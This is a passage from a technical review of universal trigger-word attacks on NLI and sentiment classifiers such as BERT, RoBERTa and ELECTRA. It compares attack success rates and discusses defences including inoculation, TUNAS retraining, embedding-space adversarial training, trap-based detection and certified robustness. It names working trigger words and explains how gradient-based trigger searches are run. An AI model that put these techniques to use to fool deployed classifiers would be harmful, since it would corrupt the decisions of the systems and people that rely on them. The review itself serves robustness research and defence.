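Each classifier either learned its own word vectors or took them from GloVe or FastText (both sets of fixed word vectors) or from the last layer of BERT. The researchers froze the pretrained vectors during training, then ran the 2019 search for three-word triggers.

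The table gives attack success rates in per cent for two sentiment data sets (SST-2 and Yelp) and one news topic data set (AG News), in that order. Eligible texts are all texts outside the target class, including any that the model misclassifies without a trigger.

| Word vectors | LSTM | Convolutional | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not pretrained | 53 / 55 / 30 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 43 / 15 / 2 |
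| GloVe | 43 / 81 / 30 | 100 / 91 / 88 | 100 / 97 / 0 |
| FastText | 85 / 58 / 20 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 / 10 |
| BERT, frozen | 43 / 16 / 0 | 25 / 24 / 4 | 16 / 10 / 0 |

Without pretrained vectors, self-attention models were the least vulnerable on all three data sets and convolutional models were the most vulnerable. This is probably because convolutional models keep only the strongest match for each filter, so a trigger that matches a filter better than anything else in the text determines that filter's output.

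On sentiment classification, self-attention had no advantage when models used GloVe or FastText vectors, so self-attention alone doesn't protect a model. The word vectors mattered at least as much as the network above them. BERT's vectors gave the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate for every network and data set.

Some of the low success rates may reflect ordinary classification errors rather than the attack. A classifier that mistakes 15% of positive reviews for negative ones has a 15% success rate by this definition even without a trigger. Li and colleagues don't report clean accuracy, so such errors could account for the entire 15% for self-attention on Yelp.

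A low rate can also mean that the search failed to find effective triggers. For the Yelp LSTM without pretrained vectors, the 2019 search reached 55%, but one of two new search variants reached 100%. Neither variant beat the 2019 search on self-attention without pretrained vectors, so those low rates are slightly stronger evidence of robustness.

The researchers suggest that self-attention relies less on giveaway words. They put the five words most correlated with the target class into SST-2 texts, one at a time. The success rate was 10% to 20% for the LSTM, 10% to 50% for the convolutional network and zero for self-attention. However, the word counts they give for SST-2 look reversed, since they show "refreshingly" only in negative reviews and "mess" almost only in positive ones. If they chose the five words from the same counts, the test may have used words for the wrong class.

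The experiment doesn't settle how a fully fine-tuned encoder would behave. Fine-tuning changes every layer of BERT, so all of them can learn which words go with which label, whereas the frozen BERT used here had never been trained on the task. When Hao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, two inserted words cut its accuracy on MultiNLI entailment pairs to 0.8%. The experiment also doesn't test recurrence alone, because the LSTM reads vectors produced by BERT's self-attention layers. Finally, the experiment used a sentiment classifier, which reads only one text, while an inference model has to compare two.

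Triggers transferred poorly between fixed word vectors and BERT's. On SST-2, words found on the LSTM with GloVe worked almost perfectly on the other two GloVe models, but on the three models with BERT vectors they achieved only 2% to 12% of what a search on the model itself achieved. The triggers in the transferred attack on ELECTRA-small came from ESIM, which also uses GloVe, so the difference in vectors may partly explain why ELECTRA-small kept a quarter of its entailment accuracy.

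### Pretraining

An experiment from 2020 varies pretraining while keeping the architecture fixed. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT-base on MultiNLI both from its pretrained weights and from random ones. They did the same from the pretrained weights of three other encoders and tested all of them on HANS, where a model that relies on shared words scores about 50%. The figures are mean accuracies in per cent over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

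| Model | MultiNLI matched | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | 67.9 (0.5) | 49.9 (0.2) |
| BERT-base | 84.5 (0.1) | 62.5 (3.4) |
| BERT-large | 86.2 (0.2) | 71.4 (0.6) |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 (0.2) | 74.1 (0.9) |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 (0.1) | 77.1 (1.6) |

Without pretraining, BERT did no better on HANS than guessing. Tu and colleagues cite earlier results in which ESIM scored 78.1% on MultiNLI, ten points higher than this BERT, but only 49.1% on HANS. Better clean accuracy therefore doesn't automatically bring better accuracy on HANS, and pretraining contributes something beyond clean accuracy.

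RoBERTa-base beat BERT-base by nearly 12 points on HANS with the same architecture. This gain can be attributed to pretraining as a whole but not to any one part of it, because RoBERTa's developers changed the text, task and length of pretraining together.

The tokenizers differed as well. The BERT models here convert all text to lower case, while the RoBERTa models keep capitals. In SNLI, "Nobody" normally starts a sentence and is capitalized, but attackers insert "nobody" in lower case. BERT receives the same token in both cases, whereas RoBERTa receives one that rarely starts a hypothesis in its training data. RoBERTa might therefore be less affected by the trigger because of capitalization, not because it understands the sentence better. Testing both spellings would settle this.

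The tokenizer also limits which triggers an attacker can search for. BERT's tokenizer would split word fragments differently after insertion, so Li and colleagues allowed only whole words, which make up 76.6% of the vocabulary. They report that this restriction hardly affected their results.

*ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2025) separates the effect of an encoder's design from that of its pretraining text by comparing three French encoders pretrained on the same corpus. On the French part of XNLI, a multilingual inference data set, the RoBERTa-type model scored 81.8%, the ModernBERT-type model 83.3% and the DeBERTa-v3-type model 84.8%. Each figure is an average of five runs, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 points. The DeBERTa-type model scored highest although it went through the corpus once and the ModernBERT-type model about three times. A second ModernBERT,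 trained on a larger and more carefully filtered corpus, scored 83.7%, which is not a clear improvement over the first.

The DeBERTa design's three-point lead over the RoBERTa design is therefore not due to better pretraining text. The English base versions that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned show a similar gap on MultiNLI, so the design may explain much of that gap too. But DeBERTa-v3 changes both the attention mechanism and the pretraining task, and Antoun and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately. They also measured only clean accuracy.

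The attack results for DeBERTa-v3 don't help to rank the encoders. The best replacement strings that Lin and colleagues found worked almost every time on all six encoders, so the results can't show which is more robust. They also fine-tuned the models differently. For example, they applied weight decay, which discourages large weights, to both BERT models and RoBERTa-base but not to RoBERTa-large or DeBERTa-v3. The six don't include ELECTRA, and none of the trigger studies compares it with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 on equal terms.

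### Rare counterexamples

Tu and colleagues also tested why pretraining helps on HANS. They suspected that pretraining on billions of words helps an encoder learn more from the few NLI training pairs that contradict a shortcut, rather than helping it handle sentence patterns missing from that data.

MultiNLI's training set contains 727 pairs, fewer than one in 500, in which every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise but the label is neutral or contradiction. In one experiment, researchers removed growing numbers of neutral and contradiction pairs, starting with those that had the most word overlap. When they had removed 6.4%, apparently of the whole training set, most of the pretrained models scored near 50% on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop.

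This is good evidence that the counterexamples are necessary. It also shows a limit of pretraining, since the pretrained encoders relied on the shortcut when there were no counterexamples.

If the same holds for single words, better pretraining may help only against triggers that have counterexamples in the training data. In SNLI, 4% of the hypotheses with "nobody" are not contradictions, and a strong encoder could learn from them that the word doesn't determine the label. All the hypotheses with "joyously" have the same label, so the data contains no counterexamples. RoBERTa or DeBERTa might therefore resist "nobody" better than BERT does but have no advantage with "joyously". None of the trigger studies tests this.

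The benefit of pretraining also depends on how hard the pattern is. Tu and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The misleading test pairs contain the same words in a different order. Pretraining didn't help on these pairs. BERT-base scored 36.1% with it and 40.6% without it, and RoBERTa-large scored 39.5%. The training set contains only 247 counterexamples, and such pairs are also harder to learn from. When the researchers trained models directly on them, accuracy rose slowly to around 90%, while models trained on HANS pairs quickly reached 100%. A single inserted word is a much simpler pattern than a reordered sentence, so a few counterexamples might help more with inserted words.

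Training on related tasks at the same time can partly make up for a lack of counterexamples. Training BERT-base on MultiNLI, SNLI and two paraphrase data sets together, with a shared encoder and a separate classification layer for each data set, raised its HANS score from 62.5% to 68.2% but lowered its MultiNLI score by 0.8 points. RoBERTa-base didn't gain, perhaps because it already learned well from the counterexamples in MultiNLI.

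### Length of fine-tuning

Pairs that contradict a shortcut take longer to learn. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 20 epochs instead of the usual two to four. BERT-base's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. The loss on neutral and contradiction pairs with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 epochs to approach zero.

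The original HANS study reported 53.8% for BERT-base, compared with 62.5% here. Different software or chance may explain part of that difference, so the curves within each run are better evidence for the effect of longer training.

Lin et al. and Verma and Agarwal stopped early by this standard, after two or three epochs, so their encoders may have been more vulnerable than they would have been after ten. But longer training could also strengthen a model's reliance on a word like "joyously", since the word appears in every epoch with the same label. Finding out would require measuring the attack after each epoch.

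### Base and large models

Comparing the base and large versions of an encoder comes closest to isolating the effect of size, because both versions share the same pretraining text and task. In Tu and colleagues' results on HANS, BERT-large scored 8.9 points higher than BERT-base, and RoBERTa-large scored 3.0 points higher than RoBERTa-base. Both gaps are well above what variation between five fine-tuning runs would produce. However, all five runs of each model start from the same pretrained weights, so the averages don't measure how much scores would vary between pretraining runs.

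Size brought no clear benefit against word substitution in a 2025 study. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, attacked encoders that detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They used TextFooler and a second substitution method, and counted success only on texts that the model had classified correctly. They fine-tuned each model on 600 examples, either directly or after a first round of training on 12,000 examples from one of the other bias data sets. Averaging their results over the three tasks gives these success rates in per cent:

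| Model | Direct fine-tuning | After training on a related data set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 46.5 | 53.0 |
| BERT-large | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 41.5 | 49.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 40.6 | 44.7 |

Turbal and colleagues' figures show that under direct fine-tuning, attack success rates rose with model size for BERT and hardly changed for RoBERTa, although they write that the rates fell for both. After the extra round of training, the rates increased less for the larger models. Most of these differences are only a few percentage points, and they come from test sets of 1,000 texts and models trained on very little data. The attacks also tailored the change to each text, so the results are at most weak evidence about trigger words.

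None of the trigger studies on NLI compares a base encoder with a large one.

### Variation between runs

Two copies of the same encoder can also differ after otherwise identical fine-tuning, because the starting weights of the new classification layer and the order of the training pairs are random. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only these two factors. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The HANS rows cover only pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

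| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI matched | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, any words from the premise | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| HANS, any unbroken stretch | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, any clause or phrase | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| HANS, swapped subject and object | 0 | 19 | 66 |

(The last row is one of the five kinds of pair in the "any words" row.)

On MultiNLI, any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average, and all 100 copies labeled the same two thirds of the development set correctly. A user could not tell from these results which copy gets two thirds of the subject–object swaps right and which gets none.

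The original HANS study tested a single BERT, which got every pair with a swapped subject and object wrong, whereas the 100 copies averaged 19% accuracy on these pairs. The study's broader conclusion still holds, because even the best copy failed on most of the pairs whose hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise.

McCoy and colleagues think that training can reach many solutions that fit MultiNLI equally well, and that chance determines which one it reaches. Later work on the same 100 models supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues that the models that did well on the first kind of HANS pair and those that did badly lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

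Other encoders' scores also vary between training runs, including on tests closer to a trigger attack. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained each of eight models ten times and compared the spread of scores on each test with the spread on MultiNLI, after adjusting for test-set size. For RoBERTa-large, the spread was 12 times as large on the negation stress test and 10 times as large on word overlap, compared with 2.7 and 3.7 times for BERT-base. If the standard deviation on MultiNLI is 0.1 to 0.2 points, as in Tu and colleagues' runs, then RoBERTa-large's on the negation test is roughly 1 to 2.5 points. The 31 points that RoBERTa lost on that test are far outside this range, but its 1.7-point lead over BERT is within it.

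Larger models can also be less predictable. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports standard deviations of 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 points for BERT-large over 1,000 fine-tuning runs on a small paraphrase data set. Comparing one base model with one large model is therefore less reliable than the base model's stability suggests. Zhou and colleagues found that BERT-large varied more than BERT-base on HANS, but RoBERTa-large varied less than RoBERTa-base.

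### Why trigger results may vary more than clean accuracy

Zhou and colleagues traced most of the instability to examples whose predictions change together. Let c_i be 1 if a model gets example i right and 0 if it doesn't. Across training runs, the variance of the accuracy on n examples is:

Var(accuracy) = (1/n²) · [ Σ_i Var(c_i) + Σ_{i≠j} Cov(c_i, c_j) ]

The first sum measures how unstable single predictions are, and this instability mostly averages out over a large test set. The second measures how much pairs of predictions change together, and a larger test set doesn't remove this effect.

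Suppose a model classifies each of 1,000 test examples correctly in half of the runs. The standard deviation of its accuracy across runs is 1.6 points if the predictions are independent, but 10 points if every pair of predictions has a correlation of 0.04.

Predictions on HANS are highly correlated because its pairs come from 30 templates. A trigger test puts the same word into every pair, so its predictions could easily be correlated too. If one training run produces a model that associates "nobody" slightly more strongly with contradiction, thousands of predictions shift in the same direction. Verma and Agarwal tested a thousand pairs per label, which gives a precise result for their copy of ELECTRA-small but not for ELECTRA-small in general.

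The number of runs needed depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. If accuracy under attack has a standard deviation of σ between runs, and they average k runs for each of two models, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/k). To detect a difference d at twice the standard error, they need:

k ≥ 8σ²/d²

If the standard deviation across training runs (σ) is 12 points, as it is for the most variable group of HANS pairs, detecting a 10-point difference between two models takes 12 runs of each. With one run of each, the difference would have to be about 34 points to be detectable. σ is unknown for triggers because none of the trigger studies on encoders reports repeated training runs.

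Choosing the copy with the best development score doesn't reliably select the one that does best on stress tests. Zhou and colleagues saved each model at many points during training and compared its scores on different tests. Scores on SNLI and the two MultiNLI sets had correlations above 0.95 with one another, but low correlations with scores on the stress tests.

Finding σ for a known trigger would need no new training, because McCoy and colleagues have published the weights of all 100 copies. Anyone could put "nobody" in front of the same MultiNLI hypotheses, run every copy, and measure how much the results vary.

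## Training on attacked examples

The most direct way to repair a model fooled by trigger words is to insert such words at the start of some training hypotheses, keep the labels, and train the model a little longer. Accuracy under attack usually recovers, but it can do so for reasons that have little to do with better inference, which makes it hard to tell what the model has learned.

### Inoculation

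Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this kind of retraining into a diagnostic test. (This is not the Liu group behind RoBERTa.) They take a model that does well on its original test set and badly on a "challenge" set, such as one of the stress tests. They continue its training on a few challenge examples, stopping when accuracy on the original development set hasn't improved for five epochs, and then measure accuracy on both test sets again. They distinguish three outcomes:

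| | Original test set | Challenge test set | Interpretation | NLI stress tests with this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | Stays high | Rises to about the same level | The original training data lacked variety | Word overlap, negation |
| Outcome 2 | Unchanged | Unchanged | This kind of model can't adapt to the challenge | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| Outcome 3 | Falls | May rise or not | The two data sets conflict in some way | Numerical reasoning |

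The NLI results come from ESIM and the decomposable attention model, both trained on MultiNLI. With 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the MultiNLI training set, ESIM recovered over 90% of its lost accuracy on the word-overlap and negation tests. The evidence for outcome 2 is weaker, at least for length mismatch, because ESIM had lost only 2.5% on that test.

A model can recover quickly on a test without learning the skill the test is meant to measure. ESIM closed the whole gap on the numerical reasoning test after training on 100 examples, which is too few to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules answer more than 80% of that test correctly. For instance, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. The model probably learned rules like these, which don't hold in MultiNLI, and its accuracy there fell.

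Outcome 1 can be just as narrow. The word-overlap and negation tests each add one fixed phrase, so a model can pass by learning to ignore that phrase. When Naik and colleagues retrained a recurrent network on examples containing "and false is not true", its accuracy recovered on examples with that phrase but not on examples with "green is not red".

Large encoders don't always get outcome 1 either. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes inoculating RoBERTa-large with 100 to 300 altered examples of inference from tables. Accuracy improved on the harder altered examples but fell on the original test sets, which is outcome 3. Those alterations changed the content of the hypothesis or the table, so the model had to learn more than to ignore a stray word.

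### Retraining ELECTRA-small on known triggers

Verma and Agarwal applied inoculation to trigger words in 2024. They drew 6,000 pairs from SNLI's training set, put triggers in front of 3,000 of the hypotheses, and left the other 3,000 alone. They then trained their ELECTRA-small model on this mixture for one epoch. With batches of 256, that is only 24 updates, compared with about 6,400 in the original training. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

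| Correct label | No trigger, before | No trigger, after | Trigger, before | Trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2 | 88.9 | 25.8 | 90.1 |
| Neutral | 86.7 | 84.8 | 25.8 | 87.5 |
| Contradiction | 91.1 | 91.2 | 83.6 | 92.0 |
| Average | 89.3 | 88.3 | 45.1 | 89.9 |

Twenty-four updates removed all the measured damage and lowered clean accuracy by one point. Verma and Agarwal conclude that the model unlearned the correlations between the trigger words and the labels.

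The scores in the last column are slightly higher than that explanation implies. For every label, the retrained model does better with a trigger than without one. With triggers, it gets about 46 more of the 2,944 pairs right and scores higher than the original model did on clean pairs. If the trigger words had simply lost their influence, adding them would make no difference on average.

One possible reason is that the triggers reveal the label. In the test sets, each label has its own triggers, with "nobody" in front of entailment pairs, "cats" in front of neutral ones and "joyously" in front of contradictions. If the training set used the same pairing, the model could replace one word–label correlation with another, learning that "nobody" now signals entailment.

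The paper doesn't establish whether this happened. Verma and Agarwal write that the triggers had a "uniform distribution" in the training set, which could mean that each trigger appeared equally often with all three labels, or only that the triggers were equally common. In the first case, the trigger would not help a model predict the label. The surplus of 46 pairs suggests some leakage, but it is small enough that chance could explain much of it. A model that fully exploited such a cue would score close to 100%, though 24 updates may be too few to learn it fully. Counting how often each trigger appears with each label in the training set would answer the question.

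### Ignoring the extra word

Lin and colleagues raised a different objection to this kind of training in 2023. A model trained on attacks that always appear in the same place can learn to ignore that place, which they call a degenerate solution. The evidence comes from reading comprehension, where attackers added a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. Models trained on these passages overcame the attack by learning to ignore the last sentence, as Liu and colleagues also note.

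Ignoring "cats" in front of "a funny human kicking" is reasonable behaviour and might satisfy a developer who expects stray words only at the front, but an attacker could put the word elsewhere. Ignoring a word at the front is also easy to learn from SNLI, where a trigger usually comes before a complete sentence. In "nobody a woman makes a purchase", the model only has to notice that "nobody" doesn't belong before "a woman".

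Verma and Agarwal's retrained model may therefore have learned any of three things, or a mixture. The next table shows what each would predict if they ran further tests:

| Test of the retrained model | The words lost their influence | It skips a stray first word | The trigger reveals the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known trigger, in front of pairs with a different label | Few errors | Few errors | Many errors |
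| New trigger, in front of the hypothesis | Many errors | Few errors | Many errors |
| Known trigger and its usual label, but in mid-sentence | Few errors | Many errors | Few errors |

They report none of these tests. The sentence pairs in their final test were new to the model, but the triggers came from the same set as in training. They also didn't run a new search against the retrained model. The original search used ESIM, and retraining ELECTRA wouldn't change the triggers ESIM produces. A proper check would need either words further down ESIM's list or a search with ELECTRA's own gradients.

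The researchers seem to have built the data for one useful control. *snli random*, the data card for their random-word set, lists a training set of 6,000 pairs in which half the hypotheses begin with a random word. The paper reports no model trained on it. If such a model also resisted "nobody", it must have learned to ignore the first word, since its training would not have singled out that trigger.

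Retraining also carries over doubtful labels. If a pair keeps its entailment label after "nobody" is added to the front, the model may learn a wrong answer. It could also become less accurate on real sentences that begin with "Nobody". Such sentences are rare in SNLI, so the harm would hardly affect overall clean accuracy, and Verma and Agarwal don't report accuracy on them separately.

### Searching again during training

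Lin and colleagues designed their method, TUNAS, to avoid the degenerate solution. Instead of adding a string to the hypothesis, they replace the whole hypothesis with it. The model then can't ignore the string and judge the original sentence, because the original sentence is gone. Training works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the encoder on ordinary batches, as usual.
2. At 40 evenly spaced points in the training, search for strings that the current model judges entailed by many premises. The strings are five to seven words long.
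3. Keep only those strings that succeed on more than a third of the premises.
4. At a random 30% of the training steps, add as many attacked pairs as there are ordinary ones. Each attacked pair joins a real premise to one of the strings and has the label neutral.

Because the search starts afresh 40 times, the model can't resist the attack just by memorising one list of strings. Whenever it learns to reject some, the next search looks for others that still work. For BERT-base on SNLI, a new search starts about every 860 updates, and the model trains on roughly 330,000 attacked pairs, a hundred times as many as in Verma and Agarwal's experiment.

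Lin and colleagues' claim that augmenting the training data with the strings takes few resources is true of the labelling, since every string gets the same label automatically, but the search requires a lot of computation. With the published settings, 40 searches can take 200 million predictions or more, while ordinary fine-tuning of this model processes about 1.1 million pairs.

BERT-base and BERT-large were retrained, and a new search was then run against each model. This is a much harder test than reusing old triggers, because the attacker can respond to the defence. The mean success rate of the 500 strings the search returned fell from above 79% to below 5%, and more than 80% of the strings succeeded on fewer than 10% of premises. The table gives clean accuracy and the success rate of the best new string, in per cent. For MultiNLI, the two success rates are for the matched and mismatched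 sets.

| Model | Training data | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, TUNAS | Best string after TUNAS | Its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | SNLI | 89.6 | 89.2 | human person played outside. | 32.4 |
| BERT-large | SNLI | 91.9 | 91.9 | The man ps up. | 27.2 |
| BERT-base | MultiNLI | 84.0 | 83.6 | We can cross concerns. | 28.1 / 33.4 |
| BERT-large | MultiNLI | 86.3 | 86.6 | Something receives recognizable involvement. | 27.3 / 38.6 |

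Clean accuracy moved by less than half a point in either direction, which is hard to tell from sampling error.

Before TUNAS, the best strings worked on almost every premise. Afterwards, their success rates were 27% to 39%, close to the cut-off in step 3. The cut-off may explain these rates, because training never corrects the model's errors on strings that succeed on less than a third of the premises.

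In some of the remaining successful attacks, the model is right to predict entailment, because "Human person played outside", though clumsy, follows from a fair number of photograph captions. A lower cut-off would catch more bad strings, but it would also label more vague but true statements neutral, which would teach the model to reject real entailments. Nobody relabelled the string against each premise, so the share of real errors in that 32% is unknown.

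A damaging string may exist even if the search doesn't find one. The search follows gradients, and training can make them less informative without making the strings harmless. The search can also miss good candidates, as the 2019 version did with eight-word triggers on ESIM. Testing the old strings on the retrained models would be a simple extra check, but Lin and colleagues don't report doing this.

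### Grammatical strings and single premises

Most of the strings in training were gibberish, so BERT may have learned only to label gibberish "neutral". To test this, Lin and colleagues again used the 300 complete sentences from the development data that the model accepted most often. This test doesn't use gradients, so uninformative gradients can't explain a good result.

On SNLI, TUNAS lowered the success rate of these sentences by an average of 31% for BERT-base and 21% for BERT-large. On MultiNLI, it lowered the rate by 27% for BERT-large, the only model such sentences had worked against. The paper doesn't specify whether these figures are percentage points. The training therefore helped against more than gibberish, although the effect is far smaller than the fall from 79% to 5%.

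Two things weaken this result. According to the list of settings, the searches during SNLI training seem to have started partly from sentences of this kind, so the test on SNLI isn't fully independent. The MultiNLI searches started only from randomly chosen hypotheses. The larger problem is again that the sentences are vague, so a lower success rate for one like "There is a person" would mean more wrong answers. The stable clean accuracy suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale.

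TUNAS also worked on string lengths that it hadn't used. The retrained models were more resistant at every length tested, from 5 to 23 words.

Lin and colleagues also searched one premise at a time with the retrained models, using 100 premises from SNLI. For "A young man is standing staring at something", the ordinary BERT-base produced "a human person was standing. at thisceded". The retrained model produced "A human human is standing staring at something", which is still odd but describes the right scene. Ten people compared the two models' strings for each of 200 cases. They couldn't decide in 22% of responses, and they chose the retrained model's string in 84% of the rest.

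Retraining reduced the underlying fault but didn't remove it. The model still gave its odd paraphrase a higher entailment probability (98.9%) than an exact copy of the premise (98.3%), though the gap had narrowed from 2.5 points to 0.6. Retraining also made at least one prediction worse. For a premise about a dog and a goose swimming, the entailment probability of the neutral hypothesis "The goose has something in its mouth" rose from 64% to 82%. This single example is little evidence of how often that happens.

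Lin and colleagues retrained only the two BERT models, although their attack worked equally well on RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3. They also didn't test the retrained models on inserted triggers, and there is little reason to expect retraining to help much against them. TUNAS trains a model to answer "neutral" to odd input, but trigger words like "nobody" and "sad" already make the model less likely to predict entailment, so a retrained model might even do worse on entailment pairs.

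### Repeated rounds against inserted triggers

The obvious next experiment would combine the two designs, using inserted triggers and repeating the trigger search after each round of retraining. A limited literature search found no such experiment on an NLI encoder, and no 2025 or 2026 comparison of defences against trigger attacks on one. The nearest recent result, from Arockiaraj and colleagues (2026), is on sentiment analysis.

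Their procedure alternates between attack and training. In each round they search for three-word triggers against the current model, put them in front of a share of the training reviews, and train for up to five epochs. After 100 rounds, which took about two hours, they measured accuracy on ordinary reviews and under an attack that turns negative predictions positive:

| Training | Accuracy without triggers | Accuracy under attack |
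|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.5 | 3.0 |
| Original data, plus reviews with triggers | 78.0 | 32.9 |
| Only reviews with triggers | 83.9 | 48.8 |

(The abstract gives the starting accuracy under attack as 12%, which matches the result for one of their natural-sounding triggers.)

Even the best version recovered only a little over half of the lost accuracy, while Verma and Agarwal's model recovered all of it. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but the difference is in the direction expected if retraining on a fixed set of triggers mainly protects against that set. Progress was also slow, with accuracy under attack between 11% and 23% after 20 rounds, depending on the settings.

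Arockiaraj and colleagues infer that the weakness lay in the data, not the model, which is how Liu and colleagues interpret outcome 1. But Arockiaraj's numbers don't quite fit that outcome, since a gap of 35 points remained. Arockiaraj and colleagues also note that results fluctuated a good deal from round to round, and they report a single set of random seeds. Surprisingly, the version without any unaltered reviews did best on unaltered reviews, and I wouldn't rely on that result until someone repeats it.

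### Adversarial training in embedding space

Another family of methods doesn't search for words at all. It trains the model to withstand small shifts in the token embeddings. FreeLB and SMART, both from 2019, are well-known examples for encoders. The basic objective has two nested parts:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(e(x) + δ), y) ]

Here e(x) stands for the embeddings of the input x, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's weights, and δ is a shift whose length may not exceed ε. The inner maximum looks for the shift that raises the loss most. The outer minimum then adjusts the weights to make even that loss small. In practice, each training step runs like this:

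1. Start with a small or zero shift δ.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ and move δ a little in the direction that increases the loss.
3. If δ is now longer than ε, scale it back, and repeat step 2 a few times.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the shifted input.

FreeLB saves computation by using the gradients from all the inner steps in the weight update. SMART replaces the inner loss with a measure of how much the shift changes the model's predicted probabilities, and adds this as a penalty to the ordinary loss.

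This objective doesn't cover inserted words, for two reasons. First, the shift δ only moves the vectors already in the input, whereas a trigger adds a token and moves all the later tokens along by one position. Second, the embeddings of two different words usually lie much further apart than ε. Even if the training inputs already had a filler word such as "the" in front of the hypothesis, and the attack only had to swap it for "nobody", δ would usually be too small to reproduce the swap.

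In the invented example from the trigger search, the gradient was (0.5, −1.0), with a length of 1.12, and the best candidate word lay 1.41 away from the current one. By the linear estimate, swapping them would lower the target label's loss by 1.5. With ε = 0.1, the same estimate gives a maximum reduction of 0.1 × 1.12, or 0.11, for any permitted shift. Training against shifts of that size does not constrain the model's output at a distance of 1.41.

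Some protection might still carry over. If the training makes the loss flatter around each input, the gradient g gets shorter, so the estimated effect (e′ − e)·g of every swap shrinks. But the linear estimate is least reliable for the distant words that matter here.

Training against a separate worst shift for each example would also protect against one word shared by all of them if the word's effect lay within the permitted shifts. A trigger has to be the same for every example, which δ does not, but the size of its effect isn't limited as δ's is. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that models trained against small, input-specific changes still fail under universal attacks. The work they cite for this is on images, so their argument lacks a direct test on text.

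### Detecting triggers

A system can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to reject attacked inputs. A language model can flag improbable text such as "nobody a woman makes a purchase", but much ordinary input is improbable too. SNLI's hypotheses include "two girls were ther" and "Three people look at something they don't loke", both in the *snli random* preview. A filter strict enough to catch every stray word would reject many harmless sentences, and natural-sounding triggers would be harder for it to detect.

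DARCY, a method from 2021, instead sets a trap for the attacker. While training the classifier, the defender plants words that push its predictions strongly towards a label. An attacker who runs a gradient search on this classifier tends to find the planted words or close relatives of them, because they seem to have the largest effect. A second classifier then checks whether an input produces the same internal pattern in the first classifier as the planted words do.

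The trap works only if the attacker searches the protected model for triggers. An attacker who takes the trigger "nobody" from an ESIM trained on the public SNLI data never encounters the planted words, and the resulting input may not resemble them. This matters for NLI because the only single-word triggers researchers have tried on a fine-tuned encoder were transferred from another model.

### Certified defences

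Testing can only show that particular attacks fail, whereas a certified defence provides a proof that no change from a stated set can alter the prediction for a given input. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on which changes the set includes.

Early certified defences for text covered word substitution. One approach gives each word a fixed list of permitted replacements and calculates, layer by layer, upper and lower bounds on each unit's value under any combination of them. If the correct label's logit remains the highest in the worst case, no combination of permitted replacements can change the prediction. This guarantee doesn't apply to triggers, because they are inserted into the text rather than substituted for existing words.

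Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of the input, takes the most common answer, and uses the size of the majority to calculate how much the input can change without changing the answer. The first versions for text covered only synonyms. Text-CRS, from 2023, extends the method to certify text classifiers against word insertion, deletion and reordering.

An NLI model guaranteed to keep its answer under every possible insertion would be wrong on some inputs. For example, inserting "not" into "the man is asleep" should change the answer. A sensible guarantee would have to exclude negation and words that weaken a claim, such as "sometimes". Even then, it would suit contradiction pairs better than entailment pairs, whose correct label can change when a word adds content.
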